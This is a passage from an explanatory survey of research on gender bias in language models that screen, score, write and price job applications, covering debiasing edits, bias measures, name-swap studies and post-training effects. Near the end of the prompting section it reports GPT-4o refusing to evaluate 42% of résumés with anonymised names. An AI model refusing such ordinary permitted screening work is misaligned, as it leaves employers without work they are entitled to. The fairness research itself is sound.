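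A company that downloads a "debiased" model and retrains it on its own records could therefore bring the bias back without knowing it. Discarding would also waste about a quarter of these biographies, including more than four fifths of those of male surgeons.

The two studies may disagree about balancing because Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in, while Steed and colleagues had already deleted them. Balanced data stop "she" from being a useful clue that someone is a nurse rather than a surgeon, so balancing had less to correct once the pronouns were gone. An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had more promising results from cleaning a model in advance. It used extra training on a related task instead of a projection, and found that the benefit could carry over to later tasks.

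Both 2022 studies concern models that a developer has trained on occupational data. Many employers now give a language model written instructions instead, without training it on such data. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found that a model's existing biases carry over when it is used this way. In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the correlation between gender bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94. The finding that pretraining matters little may therefore not apply to a chatbot that screens résumés.

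Developers sometimes defend biased software by saying that it only reflects its data. The results from Steed and colleagues partly support this, since most of the gap in their classifier came from the occupational data. But such a gap can still amplify the skew in the data, as it did for surgeons in the original experiment. The balancing results also show that developers can make the gap larger or smaller by changing how they sample the same biographies.

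### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether a method appears to work also depends on which measure researchers use. Orgad and Belinkov, who showed that the precision gap can change direction when the test data are balanced by gender, calculated nine measures for the same model. The table shows three of them. On each, 0 means no measured bias, but the scales differ, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

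| Measure | Original test data | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in true positive rate, added up | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Independence means that women and men receive the same mix of predicted occupations. They shouldn't in the original data, because more of the women are nurses. Balancing the data removes that difference and nearly all the bias measured this way. Sufficiency means that a prediction is equally reliable for women and men. It either improved or became almost five times worse, depending on how the researchers balanced the same test data. The gap in true positive rate hardly changed, which is a good reason to prefer it for this task.

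The same problem affects recent tests of language models. Kher and colleagues compared the occupations that models predicted for women and for men, using a score that is 0% if the two distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap. A perfectly accurate model would score about 23%, not 0%, based on the numbers of women and men in each occupation that Prost and colleagues list.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 28.3%, so its predictions divided women and men more than their real occupations do. SmolLM2-1.7B looks much fairer at 13.3%, but it identified only 28.7% of occupations correctly, and even a model that gave everyone the same occupation would get a perfect score.

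Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third measured bias only inside the model, without checking for it in any task the model might perform. They recommend reporting many measures or explaining why the chosen one matters. For software that filters résumés, they consider a gap between genders in true positive rate more serious than one in false positive rate, because it means suitable candidates of one gender are rejected more often.

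### Editing language models as they work

Some newer studies ask a language model for a person's occupation without first training it on the biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different names into the same biographies, using more than 3.5 million prompts for each model. How often the models correctly identified an occupation (the true positive rate) varied with how feminine the name was. Two of the paper's examples have coefficients of −0.55 and 0.68, so feminine names lowered the rate in the first case and raised it in the second. The paper looks for an explanation in how the models represent gender internally.

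Existing remedies have done little to reduce bias on this task. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested three of them on Llama 3.1, which started with 72.4% accuracy and a typical gap of 28.5 points. With the remedies, the gap ranged from 28.4 to 30.4 points. The remedy with the largest gap also had the highest accuracy, 77.1%, so improving accuracy did not reduce the gap. The paper reports that its own method, which changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt, reduced bias more.

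In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited models' internal activity during a hiring task. They gave the models 111 real IT résumés and varied only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was a Black or white woman or man. The models decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

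The simple version of the task included little information about the employer. One realistic version identified the employer as Meta and added job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Another did the same for General Motors (GM) and told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented texts about women and men, and average its internal numbers for each group, layer by layer.
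2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a gender direction *u* of length 1.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along this direction.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move its internal numbers *v* to the midpoint, at every word and in every layer:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If women's texts averaged 4 along the direction and men's averaged 2, every résumé would move to the midpoint, 3. Nullspace projection would move them all to 0. In early trials, nullspace projection damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks applied the same midpoint edit to a race direction at the same time.

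The table shows the percentage of women's applications that each model accepted minus the percentage of men's, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured women.

| Model | Simple | Meta | Meta, edited | GM, selective | GM, selective, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
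| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Models that treated women and men almost equally in the simple test mostly favoured women once the prompt described a real employer. Most IT workers are men, so these models favoured the under-represented group, and the edit removed that advantage. An employer that applied the edit to Mistral would interview fewer women.

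The gaps for race were generally larger and favoured Black candidates. Three commercial models of the time also favoured women more when the Meta details were added. The gap rose from 3.8 to 6.1 points for GPT-4o, from 1.1 to 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.7 to 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could not edit these models because the method requires access to a model's internal numbers.

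The averages make the edit look more reliable than it was, because results in opposite directions partly cancel out. With the Meta details, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Each figure comes from only 111 résumés, so some of this variation is probably chance.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed the share of applications that some models accepted. With the Meta details, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for this increase. Before the edit, the model accepted only 59% of applications from Black candidates, the racial group it favoured, so raising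 white candidates to the same level would not bring the overall rate to 67%.

The edit leaves other gender information in the model, which Karvonen and Marks did not try to erase completely. They tested the edit on a proxy for race by removing names from the résumés and adding an affiliation with a historically Black or a mostly white college. Before the edit, Mistral favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured candidates from the mostly white colleges by 1.0. They did not run a similar test with a proxy for gender, such as the women's colleges that Amazon's ranker marked down.

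## Changing only the name: how language models rate men and women overall

Most of the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women once the prompt described a real employer. Studies of other models have found bias in both directions. One from 2024 found that résumé-ranking software favoured men far more often than women, while most later studies have found a preference for women. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams tested different kinds of model and asked different questions.

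### The name-swap test

Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among Black Americans and others had names common among White Americans, and they compared how often employers called back each group. Later experiments did the same with men's and women's names.

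In a name-swap test of software, the researcher gives a model a résumé with a man's name, records the answer, clears the conversation and then submits the same résumé with a woman's name. Some versions state the candidate's gender instead. The two applications can otherwise match word for word, whereas experiments on people have to compare averages across many similar applications because a recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving twice.

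A gap between women's and men's scores doesn't show whether a model raised one group's scores or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore added a version of each résumé with no name. Some models scored both the men's and women's versions below the nameless one, and others scored both above it. Comparing only men with women would miss either effect if it was the same size for both. A DeepSeek model scored only the version with a woman's name above the nameless one, so the gap was a bonus for women rather than a penalty for men.

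### Software that ranks by similarity

The main result in favour of men comes from embedding models, which turn a whole document into one list of numbers. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three of them, all based on Mistral 7B. The researchers put men's and women's names on 554 résumés from nine occupations and measured their similarity to 571 job descriptions by calculating the cosine between the lists of numbers. For each description, they kept the 10% of résumés that were most similar and checked whether one gender's names appeared significantly more often.

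Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests. The researchers also compared men and women within each race.

| Names compared | Tests favouring men | Tests favouring women | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White names only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black names only | 4 | 18 | 5 |

The first row is the source of the paper's headline figure, that the models favoured women's names in only 11% of cases, or three tests out of 27. This figure does not measure the share of women among the selected résumés, because each test counts once, however large the lead. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, describe the ten tests without a significant difference as selection "at equal rates". That wording is too strong, because the lack of a significant difference does not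 show that the rates were equal.

The other two rows are harder to reconcile with the headline result. More tests favoured women than men among White names and among Black names, yet most tests favoured men when the researchers combined the two groups. Each comparison has its own top 10%, so the combined result doesn't have to match the separate ones, but a reversal this large is still surprising. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the biases for combinations of race and gender aren't the sum of the separate biases. This describes their results but doesn't explain why the direction changes.

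Details that have little to do with gender also changed the outcome. To mirror the US population, the researchers had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the race result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 14 tests and White names in six. When they cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the number of tests favouring women rose from three to nine. Some of the names, such as May, Hope and Kenya, also have other meanings, which could be reflected in an embedding.

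A name can probably affect the ranking because the cosines are close together. Résumés from the same occupation as the job had cosines only 0.044 higher, on average, than résumés from other occupations. Among people in the same occupation, a tiny shift in cosine could move someone into or out of the top 10%.

Embedding models are also trained differently from chatbots. Developers adjust them so that related texts get similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones, without feedback on whether an answer treats people fairly. Of the three models, only GritLM favoured women in any of the main tests, and it was the only one also trained to write text. One model is not enough to support a theory, but chat models mostly favour women too.

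### Scoring one résumé at a time

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs, and their work histories, education and skills were drawn at random from real résumés. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar qualifications.

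That average combines gaps that differ widely by race. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The gap between women and men was therefore 0.22 points among White candidates and 0.68 among Black candidates. Wilson and Caliskan's results also favour women most clearly among Black names, so the two studies agree on this point even though their overall findings are opposite.

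GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of 0.45 points out of 100 could mean that one woman in eleven got five extra points. If an employer hired everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of the candidates would get a job. White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to be hired than White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The pattern persisted when An and colleagues replaced the job title in the prompt with a full job posting.

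Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar preference in Japanese. They rewrote 60 American résumés in the standard Japanese format, made versions of each with 12 men's and 12 women's names, and asked five models to score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher overall. GPT-4o had the most consistent preference for women. Llama 3.3 had the least consistent, and its gap could be due to chance. Résumés with women's names also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most management jobs in Japan. The researchers think the models were applying a general preference for diversity rather than any knowledge of Japanese companies.

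The same study summarises earlier work by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that models modestly favoured women, and a 2024 benchmark called JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024, in separate conversations, how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Women were 14% more likely than men to get a job offer, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined. It was widest in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

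A test that measures only yes-or-no hiring decisions would miss the lower pay. The 14% is also an average over models that behaved very differently from one another, and developers have since replaced those models.

### Choosing between two candidates

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 chat models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. The study submitted each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. In about 30,000 decisions across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women, each by a statistically significant margin.

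Stating the candidates' gender as well as their names raised the figure to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and giving each label equally often to the man and the woman, brought it to parity. That was bound to happen, since the model could no longer tell which candidate was the woman, but it confirms that the CVs were balanced.

When Rozado asked the same models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10, the women's advantage was negligible, and no individual model showed a significant gap. A likely reason is that whole-number scores hide very small preferences that a forced choice reveals. A model that slightly prefers the woman of two near-identical candidates may give both 8 out of 10, but it picks her whenever it has to choose one.

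So 56.9% isn't an estimate of the share of jobs that women would get. Real applicants usually differ by more than these CVs did, and a clear difference in experience might outweigh a slight preference for one gender, though Rozado didn't test that. The test format still matters for an audit. In the paired test, men's impact ratio would be 43.1 / 56.9, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, but an employer using the same models to score applications one by one might find almost no gap.

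The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 picked the first significantly more often than the second. If the effects of order and gender add up, a woman listed first would be picked about 70% of the time and a woman listed second 43%. An employer who always put the man's CV first could therefore hire mostly men with a model that is biased toward women. Swapping the names between the two CVs keeps order from distorting the average gender gap, but a real screening tool may compare each pair only once.

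Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and also found that when the models compared two résumés, the order significantly changed which one they chose. Numerical scores generally separated stronger qualifications from weaker ones better than pass-or-fail answers did. They used names to test for race and caste bias, not gender bias, and found little or none.

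### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared models released over three years. They showed each model one candidate at a time for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to invite that person to a phone interview. To test for gender bias, they used 13 models and 48,048 pairs of candidates who differed only in their names.

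In most pairs the man and the woman got the same answer. Only the other pairs reveal a preference, so the researchers counted the pairs in which only the man got a yes (*b*) and those in which only the woman did (*c*), and used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 1,750 and *c* was 827, which gives a value of about 330. The table shows nine of the 13 models. The gap is women's rate of yes answers minus men's, in percentage points.

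| Model | Released | Yes answers (%) | Only the man | Only the woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91 | 1,750 | 827 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25 | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 57 | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 46 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 45 | 1,873 | 1,886 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49 | 1,200 | 1,502 | 0.63 |
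| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 81 | 1,738 | 1,684 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53 | 499 | 586 | 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65 | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the other twelve, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap. Most of these differences were small. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which had a gap of 5.80 points and accepted only a quarter of the candidates, so the impact ratio for men was about 0.79, just below four-fifths. The ratio was above 0.95 for every other model.

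Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal, with earlier models favouring men and later ones favouring women. There is good evidence that later models favour women, but the claim about earlier models depends on GPT-3.5 alone, and other studies of that model disagree. An and colleagues and JobFair both found that it favoured women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same June 2023 version, one of which found extensive gender bias while the other found none.

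The different tasks may explain some of this. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the candidates in the yes-or-no test, so its gap comes from the few it rejected. An and colleagues' scores covered all candidates, and their hiring example concerned the top third. A model could score women slightly lower than men near the bottom of the range and higher near the top, though nobody seems to have checked. OpenAI also released several versions under the same name. It is safer to say that GPT-3.5's preference depended on the test than that the models of 2023 favoured men.

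Some later models are exceptions too. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test with Indian job advertisements, one small model almost never chose the woman. The four 2026 models in the table all have gaps under 0.7 points, which might mean developers are getting closer to equal treatment. But each comes from a different company, and only the OpenAI models allow even a rough before-and-after comparison.

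### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues added an instruction, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to guess gender from the name. The women's advantage fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. In Llama 3.3, the advantage grew slightly and became statistically significant.

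Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking the model to explain its answer and, in a separate prompt, telling it to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating all candidates fairly. Neither prompt reliably reduced the gender gaps. With ordinary men's and women's names, the diversity statement strengthened the statistical evidence for a difference in hiring in five of the six models tested. For GPT-3.5, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance fell from about 1% to practically zero. The mention of diversity may have led the models to favor women, despite the instruction to treat candidates fairly.

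Asking the models for reasons also made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire any given applicant, depending on the rest of the prompt. An employer who added this request to reduce bias would therefore also reject more applicants.

These were only a few prompts, and another wording might work better or worse. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite Gao and Kreiss, who found that minimal changes to a prompt often shifted a model's gender bias or reversed its direction.

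Removing the name worked better in the Japanese study. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter to replace each name with a placeholder, and the women's advantage almost disappeared. As with Rozado's neutral labels, this was inevitable, because the man's and the woman's versions were now identical. The more useful finding was that GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with the placeholder. If an employer hides names to be fair, the software might not process a large share of the applications.

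### Before and after post-training

Several of these papers suggest that post-training makes models favour women. If developers use it to push hard against old stereotypes about women, they could overcorrect. Comparing old models with new ones can't show whether this explanation is right, because the models differ in many other ways and GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training.

A better comparison uses the same model before and after alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models, including ten such before-and-after pairs, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation from official data on its usual education, experience and skills. Each résumé stated the person's gender, race and disability status directly instead of hinting at them through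 a name. Each model then chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

The two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers had to separate the effect of gender from everything else. They did this with a regression, which finds the weight for each characteristic that best explains the choices:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = *β*₁(*w*_A − *w*_B) + *β*₂(*e*_A − *e*_B) + …

Here *w* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, *e* is years of education, and the remaining terms cover the other characteristics. If *β*₁ is 0, gender makes no difference. The table gives the weights for the matched pairs.

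| Characteristic | Weight before | Weight after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Stronger general skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| Higher grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Relevant technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

The paper's headline increase of 396% means that the models would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 53.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 50.6% before. Every post-trained model in the study favoured women. Women's advantage was larger than the slight one they have had in experiments with human employers.

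But the other weights rose almost as much. Before post-training, the models' choices hardly depended on the résumés and were close to random, which made every weight small. Afterwards, the models responded strongly to both qualifications and gender. Being a woman counted as much as about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it, although the first figure is imprecise. Relative to grades or technology skills, the weight on being a woman rose by 40% to 50%. Much of the 396% rise therefore comes from the models learning to do the task, and a smaller part from gender gaining importance relative to qualifications.

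The models already favoured women very slightly before post-training, so the training amplified an existing preference rather than reversing one. If they had favoured men before post-training and women afterwards, that would be stronger evidence that attempts to correct prejudice had overshot.

Wang and colleagues also found that post-trained models weighted the same general skills more heavily for women than for men. Women's advantage was about 30% smaller among candidates with no work experience, whose résumés also listed none of those skills. This suggests that the preference comes partly from how the models weight the same evidence, and not only from a fixed bonus for women.

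The matched pairs show only the combined effect of the many steps in post-training. To look for a cause, the researchers searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. About 6% of its safety examples mentioned gender. Inside the largest Olmo model, post-training shifted the effect of a candidate being a woman towards a decision to hire her. Neither finding shows which examples were responsible, but a developer could test particular examples by repeating the training without them.

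#### Women's share of the occupation

Before post-training, the models' preference for women was stronger in occupations with more women. For jobs with average pay and employment, the models chose the woman about 50% of the time in the most male-dominated occupations and 51% in the most female-dominated ones. After post-training, the figures were about 52.5% and 53.5%, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Post-training raised women's chances by a similar amount whatever their share of the occupation, but the advantage grew with pay.

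The same small preference for women in every occupation would slightly reduce the gender skew in male-dominated occupations and increase it in female-dominated ones. Suppose software selected women at 1.13 times the rate of equally qualified men. If 20% of the applicants for an engineering job were women, they would make up 22% of those selected. If 90% of the applicants for a nursing job were women, they would make up 91% of those selected.

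### What a changed name leaves out

Real résumés from women and men differ in wording as well as names. Parasurama and Sedoc, cited by Wilson and Caliskan, found that women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired. According to *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, employers may infer gender from such clues even when a résumé is anonymous.

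A name-swap test holds the rest of the résumé constant, so it can miss a serious bias. If a researcher had given Amazon's ranker a résumé that mentioned a women's chess club and changed only the name, both versions would have lost the same number of points for the word "women's". The test would have shown no bias, even though the ranker put women who had belonged to such clubs at a disadvantage.

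A model might also favour a woman's name but mark down the wording and career paths more common among women, leaving real female applicants no better off. To check this, a researcher would need real applications from men and women and an independent measure of how good the candidates were. Most of the studies above used invented or heavily edited résumés. Rozado had language models write all the CVs, and the American careers in the Japanese study would look unusual to a recruiter in Tokyo.

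The tests also rarely involve a product that an employer can buy. Wilson and Caliskan point out that vendors seldom give outsiders access, and argue that tests of open models can approximate commercial tools because vendors build on language models too. That is plausible for the underlying model, but a vendor also chooses the prompt, the cut-off score and whether to include names in the input. A product that removes names and scores applicants one by one could behave quite differently from one that compares them in pairs. The pymetrics records come from a commercial product and real applicants, but its models scored people on computer games, not résumés.

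## How the results differ between occupations

Most name-swap studies report one gap between women and men, averaged over all the jobs they tested. A model that marks women down for engineering jobs and men down for nursing jobs can have an average gap near zero, like the invented tool that screened developers and nurses. Describing such a model takes at least two numbers:

gap in an occupation = *a* + *b* × (women's share of the occupation − average share)

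The gap is women's average score minus men's, for equally qualified candidates. Here *a* is the model's general preference for women, and *b* is how much that preference grows with each percentage point of women's share of the occupation. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.06 and the average share is 47%. In the US, women are 3.5% of electricians and 87.3% of registered nurses. The gap would be −2.6 points for electricians and +2.4 for nurses, but a test that measures only *a* would show no bias.

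Real gaps may not be linear, but the formula helps sort the evidence, because studies that seem to disagree have often measured different parts of the formula.

### Résumés that models write and then score

*Automating inequality?* (2026), by Kenza Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan, covers two steps of a job application. A job seeker asks a language model to write a résumé, and an employer asks a language model to score it. The journal PNAS published the study online on November 16, 2026.

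Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model in each occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The prompts gave each applicant a gender at random and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the women's and men's résumés came from the models. The models then scored the candidates' suitability and recommended a salary.

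The project began well before these models existed. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered a plan for 45,000 CVs, some of them for applicants whose gender the model would not be given. Registering a plan makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The public part of the plan lists two outcomes, gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates, but doesn't mention comparing male-dominated with female-dominated occupations, so outsiders can't tell whether the study's most important comparison was planned.

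In an early summary, Elass reported that leading models discriminated against women, and more so when the models both wrote and screened the applications. In the published study, however, the average gap in scores was almost zero. The change of models or a different mix of occupations may explain the difference.

### What the models wrote

The women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which Antipov notes rarely lead to promotion. The Bocconi researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict whether the model had written each résumé for a woman or a man. The classifier was right 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) gives the same figure.

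This is higher than the 65% to 68% that De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers reached on real people's biographies without names and pronouns. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the texts and classifiers differ. The women and men in the biographies had real careers, which might differ in specialty, for example. But models invented the applicants' careers in the Bocconi experiment, so any differences the classifier detected between women and men came from the models.

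Earlier experiments found differences in the work histories as well as the adjectives. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 scored and wrote résumés, using 32 names that varied by race and gender. According to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's summary, it found that the model associated women's names with less experienced roles. Stanford (2025) describes a later test in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women younger and less experienced than men. When ChatGPT rated the résumés it had written, it scored older men highest, even where the women's résumés were based on the same initial information.

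Leaving out years of experience could hurt an applicant more than describing her with a friendly adjective, because many vacancies require a minimum number of years. Applicants can partly remedy this by giving the model a full work history, so that it has less to make up. When the Bocconi researchers gave the models detailed information about education and experience, the differences between women's and men's résumés became smaller.

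In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a German study, models wrote German résumés for men and women with German or Turkish names. The study found no broad gender difference in the use of "agentic" words, which suggest ambition or assertiveness, or "communal" words, which suggest warmth or cooperation. The résumés were also about equally long. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Bocconi result, because counting words from a fixed list misses differences in other words, while a classifier can use all of them. The study also found that the résumés still revealed demographic information after anonymisation.

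### Opposite gaps in the scores

The models in *Automating inequality?* scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women. They scored women higher than men by about the same amount in occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs. Across all 98 occupations, the gaps nearly cancelled out.

Relative to the applicants, these models amplify the gender skew in both kinds of occupation. The applicants differed only in gender and in what the models had written about them, so a tool that reflected this pool would have selected women and men at the same rate. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), compares the models to a mirror of the labour market, which slightly understates their effect.

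A gap of 2.7% matters to applicants near the cut-off, but would be too small to matter to most applicants. In an invented example, men's scores are spread evenly between 60 and 90, and women's between 58 and 88. The averages are 75 and 73, a difference of 2.7%. With a pass mark of 75, half of the men pass, compared with 43% of the women.

The Bocconi researchers simulated this step with the models' scores. In occupations where women are under 10% of workers, women's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. Whether this gap fails the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If 50% of men pass, women's impact ratio is 0.90, but if 20% of men pass and the gap stays the same, it is 0.76. At the 50% pass rate, an applicant pool that is 8% women would produce a shortlist that is 7.3% women.

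#### Separating the writing from the scoring

A woman could score lower because the model wrote her a weaker résumé or because the model that scored it penalized résumés labeled as women's. Researchers can separate these causes by labeling a résumé written for one gender with the other. The scores in this table are invented.

| Résumé | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a man | 75 | 74 |
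| Written for a woman | 74 | 73 |

The full gap is the score in the bottom right minus the score in the top left, and it divides into two parts:

73 − 75 = (74 − 75) + (73 − 74)

The first bracket measures the effect of the writing by changing the text while keeping the label, and the second measures the effect of the scoring by changing the label on the same text.

According to Antipov, the models in the Bocconi experiments could score the same document differently when the stated gender changed, and the wording they had generated earlier also affected the result. Hiding applicants' gender would therefore remove only part of the gap.

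Wording such as "supportive colleague" could lower a score because the model treats it as a sign that the applicant is a woman, or as poor evidence that the applicant can repair an engine. Separating the effect of the text from that of the label doesn't show which explanation is right. The second would be easier to defend if applicants had chosen the phrase themselves, but here a model chose it based on their gender.

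### Recommended pay

When given the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the actual pay gap between women and men is especially large. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the actual pay gap.

A job seeker may take the model's figure as objective and ask for less at the interview. The gap could then affect their pay even if no employer used the software.

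The researchers also repeated the test with men's and women's names in place of a stated gender. Five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps. GPT 5.4 did the opposite, so the direction of its bias depended on how the prompt conveyed gender.

### Which Indian jobs go to "Ms. X"

With their Indian job advertisements, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested far more vacancies than anyone else, though with smaller models and no résumés. The models read only each job's title and description before choosing between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The researchers calculated the callback rate for women as

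callback rate = times the model chose Ms. X / times it chose either candidate

This leaves out the answers that chose neither, which made up 6% of Llama-3.1's answers and at most 1.5% of any other model's. The advertisements were in English, and about 93% were for service jobs, so factory and farm work had little influence on the results.

Women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated fields such as construction and extraction, and higher in fields associated with women, such as personal care. The table shows the pay gaps for all six models, which eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* quotes from the paper. The gaps are in log points, and a gap of *x* log points is a percentage difference of *e*^(*x*/100) − 1.

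| Model | Gap in log points | Advertised pay where the model chose the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 15 | 16% higher |
| Granite | −9 | 9% lower |
| Llama-3.1 | −9 | 9% lower |
| Qwen | −14 | 13% lower |
| Gemma | −65 | 48% lower |
| Ministral | −84 | 57% lower |

Only 36% of the advertisements stated a salary range, so these gaps describe a minority of the jobs.

Gemma is the clearest example of how an average can mislead. It chose the woman more often than any other model, so an ordinary name-swap test would class it as strongly biased in favour of women. But when the researchers adjusted every model to choose women half the time, Gemma divided women and men between occupations more sharply than the rest. Both *a* and *b* in the formula at the start were large for Gemma.

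#### The pull of the wording

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi studied which parts of a job advertisement led Llama-3.1 to choose a woman. They sorted the skills mentioned in the advertisements into 37 categories, using word embeddings trained on advertisements from the same portal. The model was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned career counselling, writing or recruitment skills, and less likely when it mentioned coding, hardware or financial skills.

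They then looked at individual words, in three steps:

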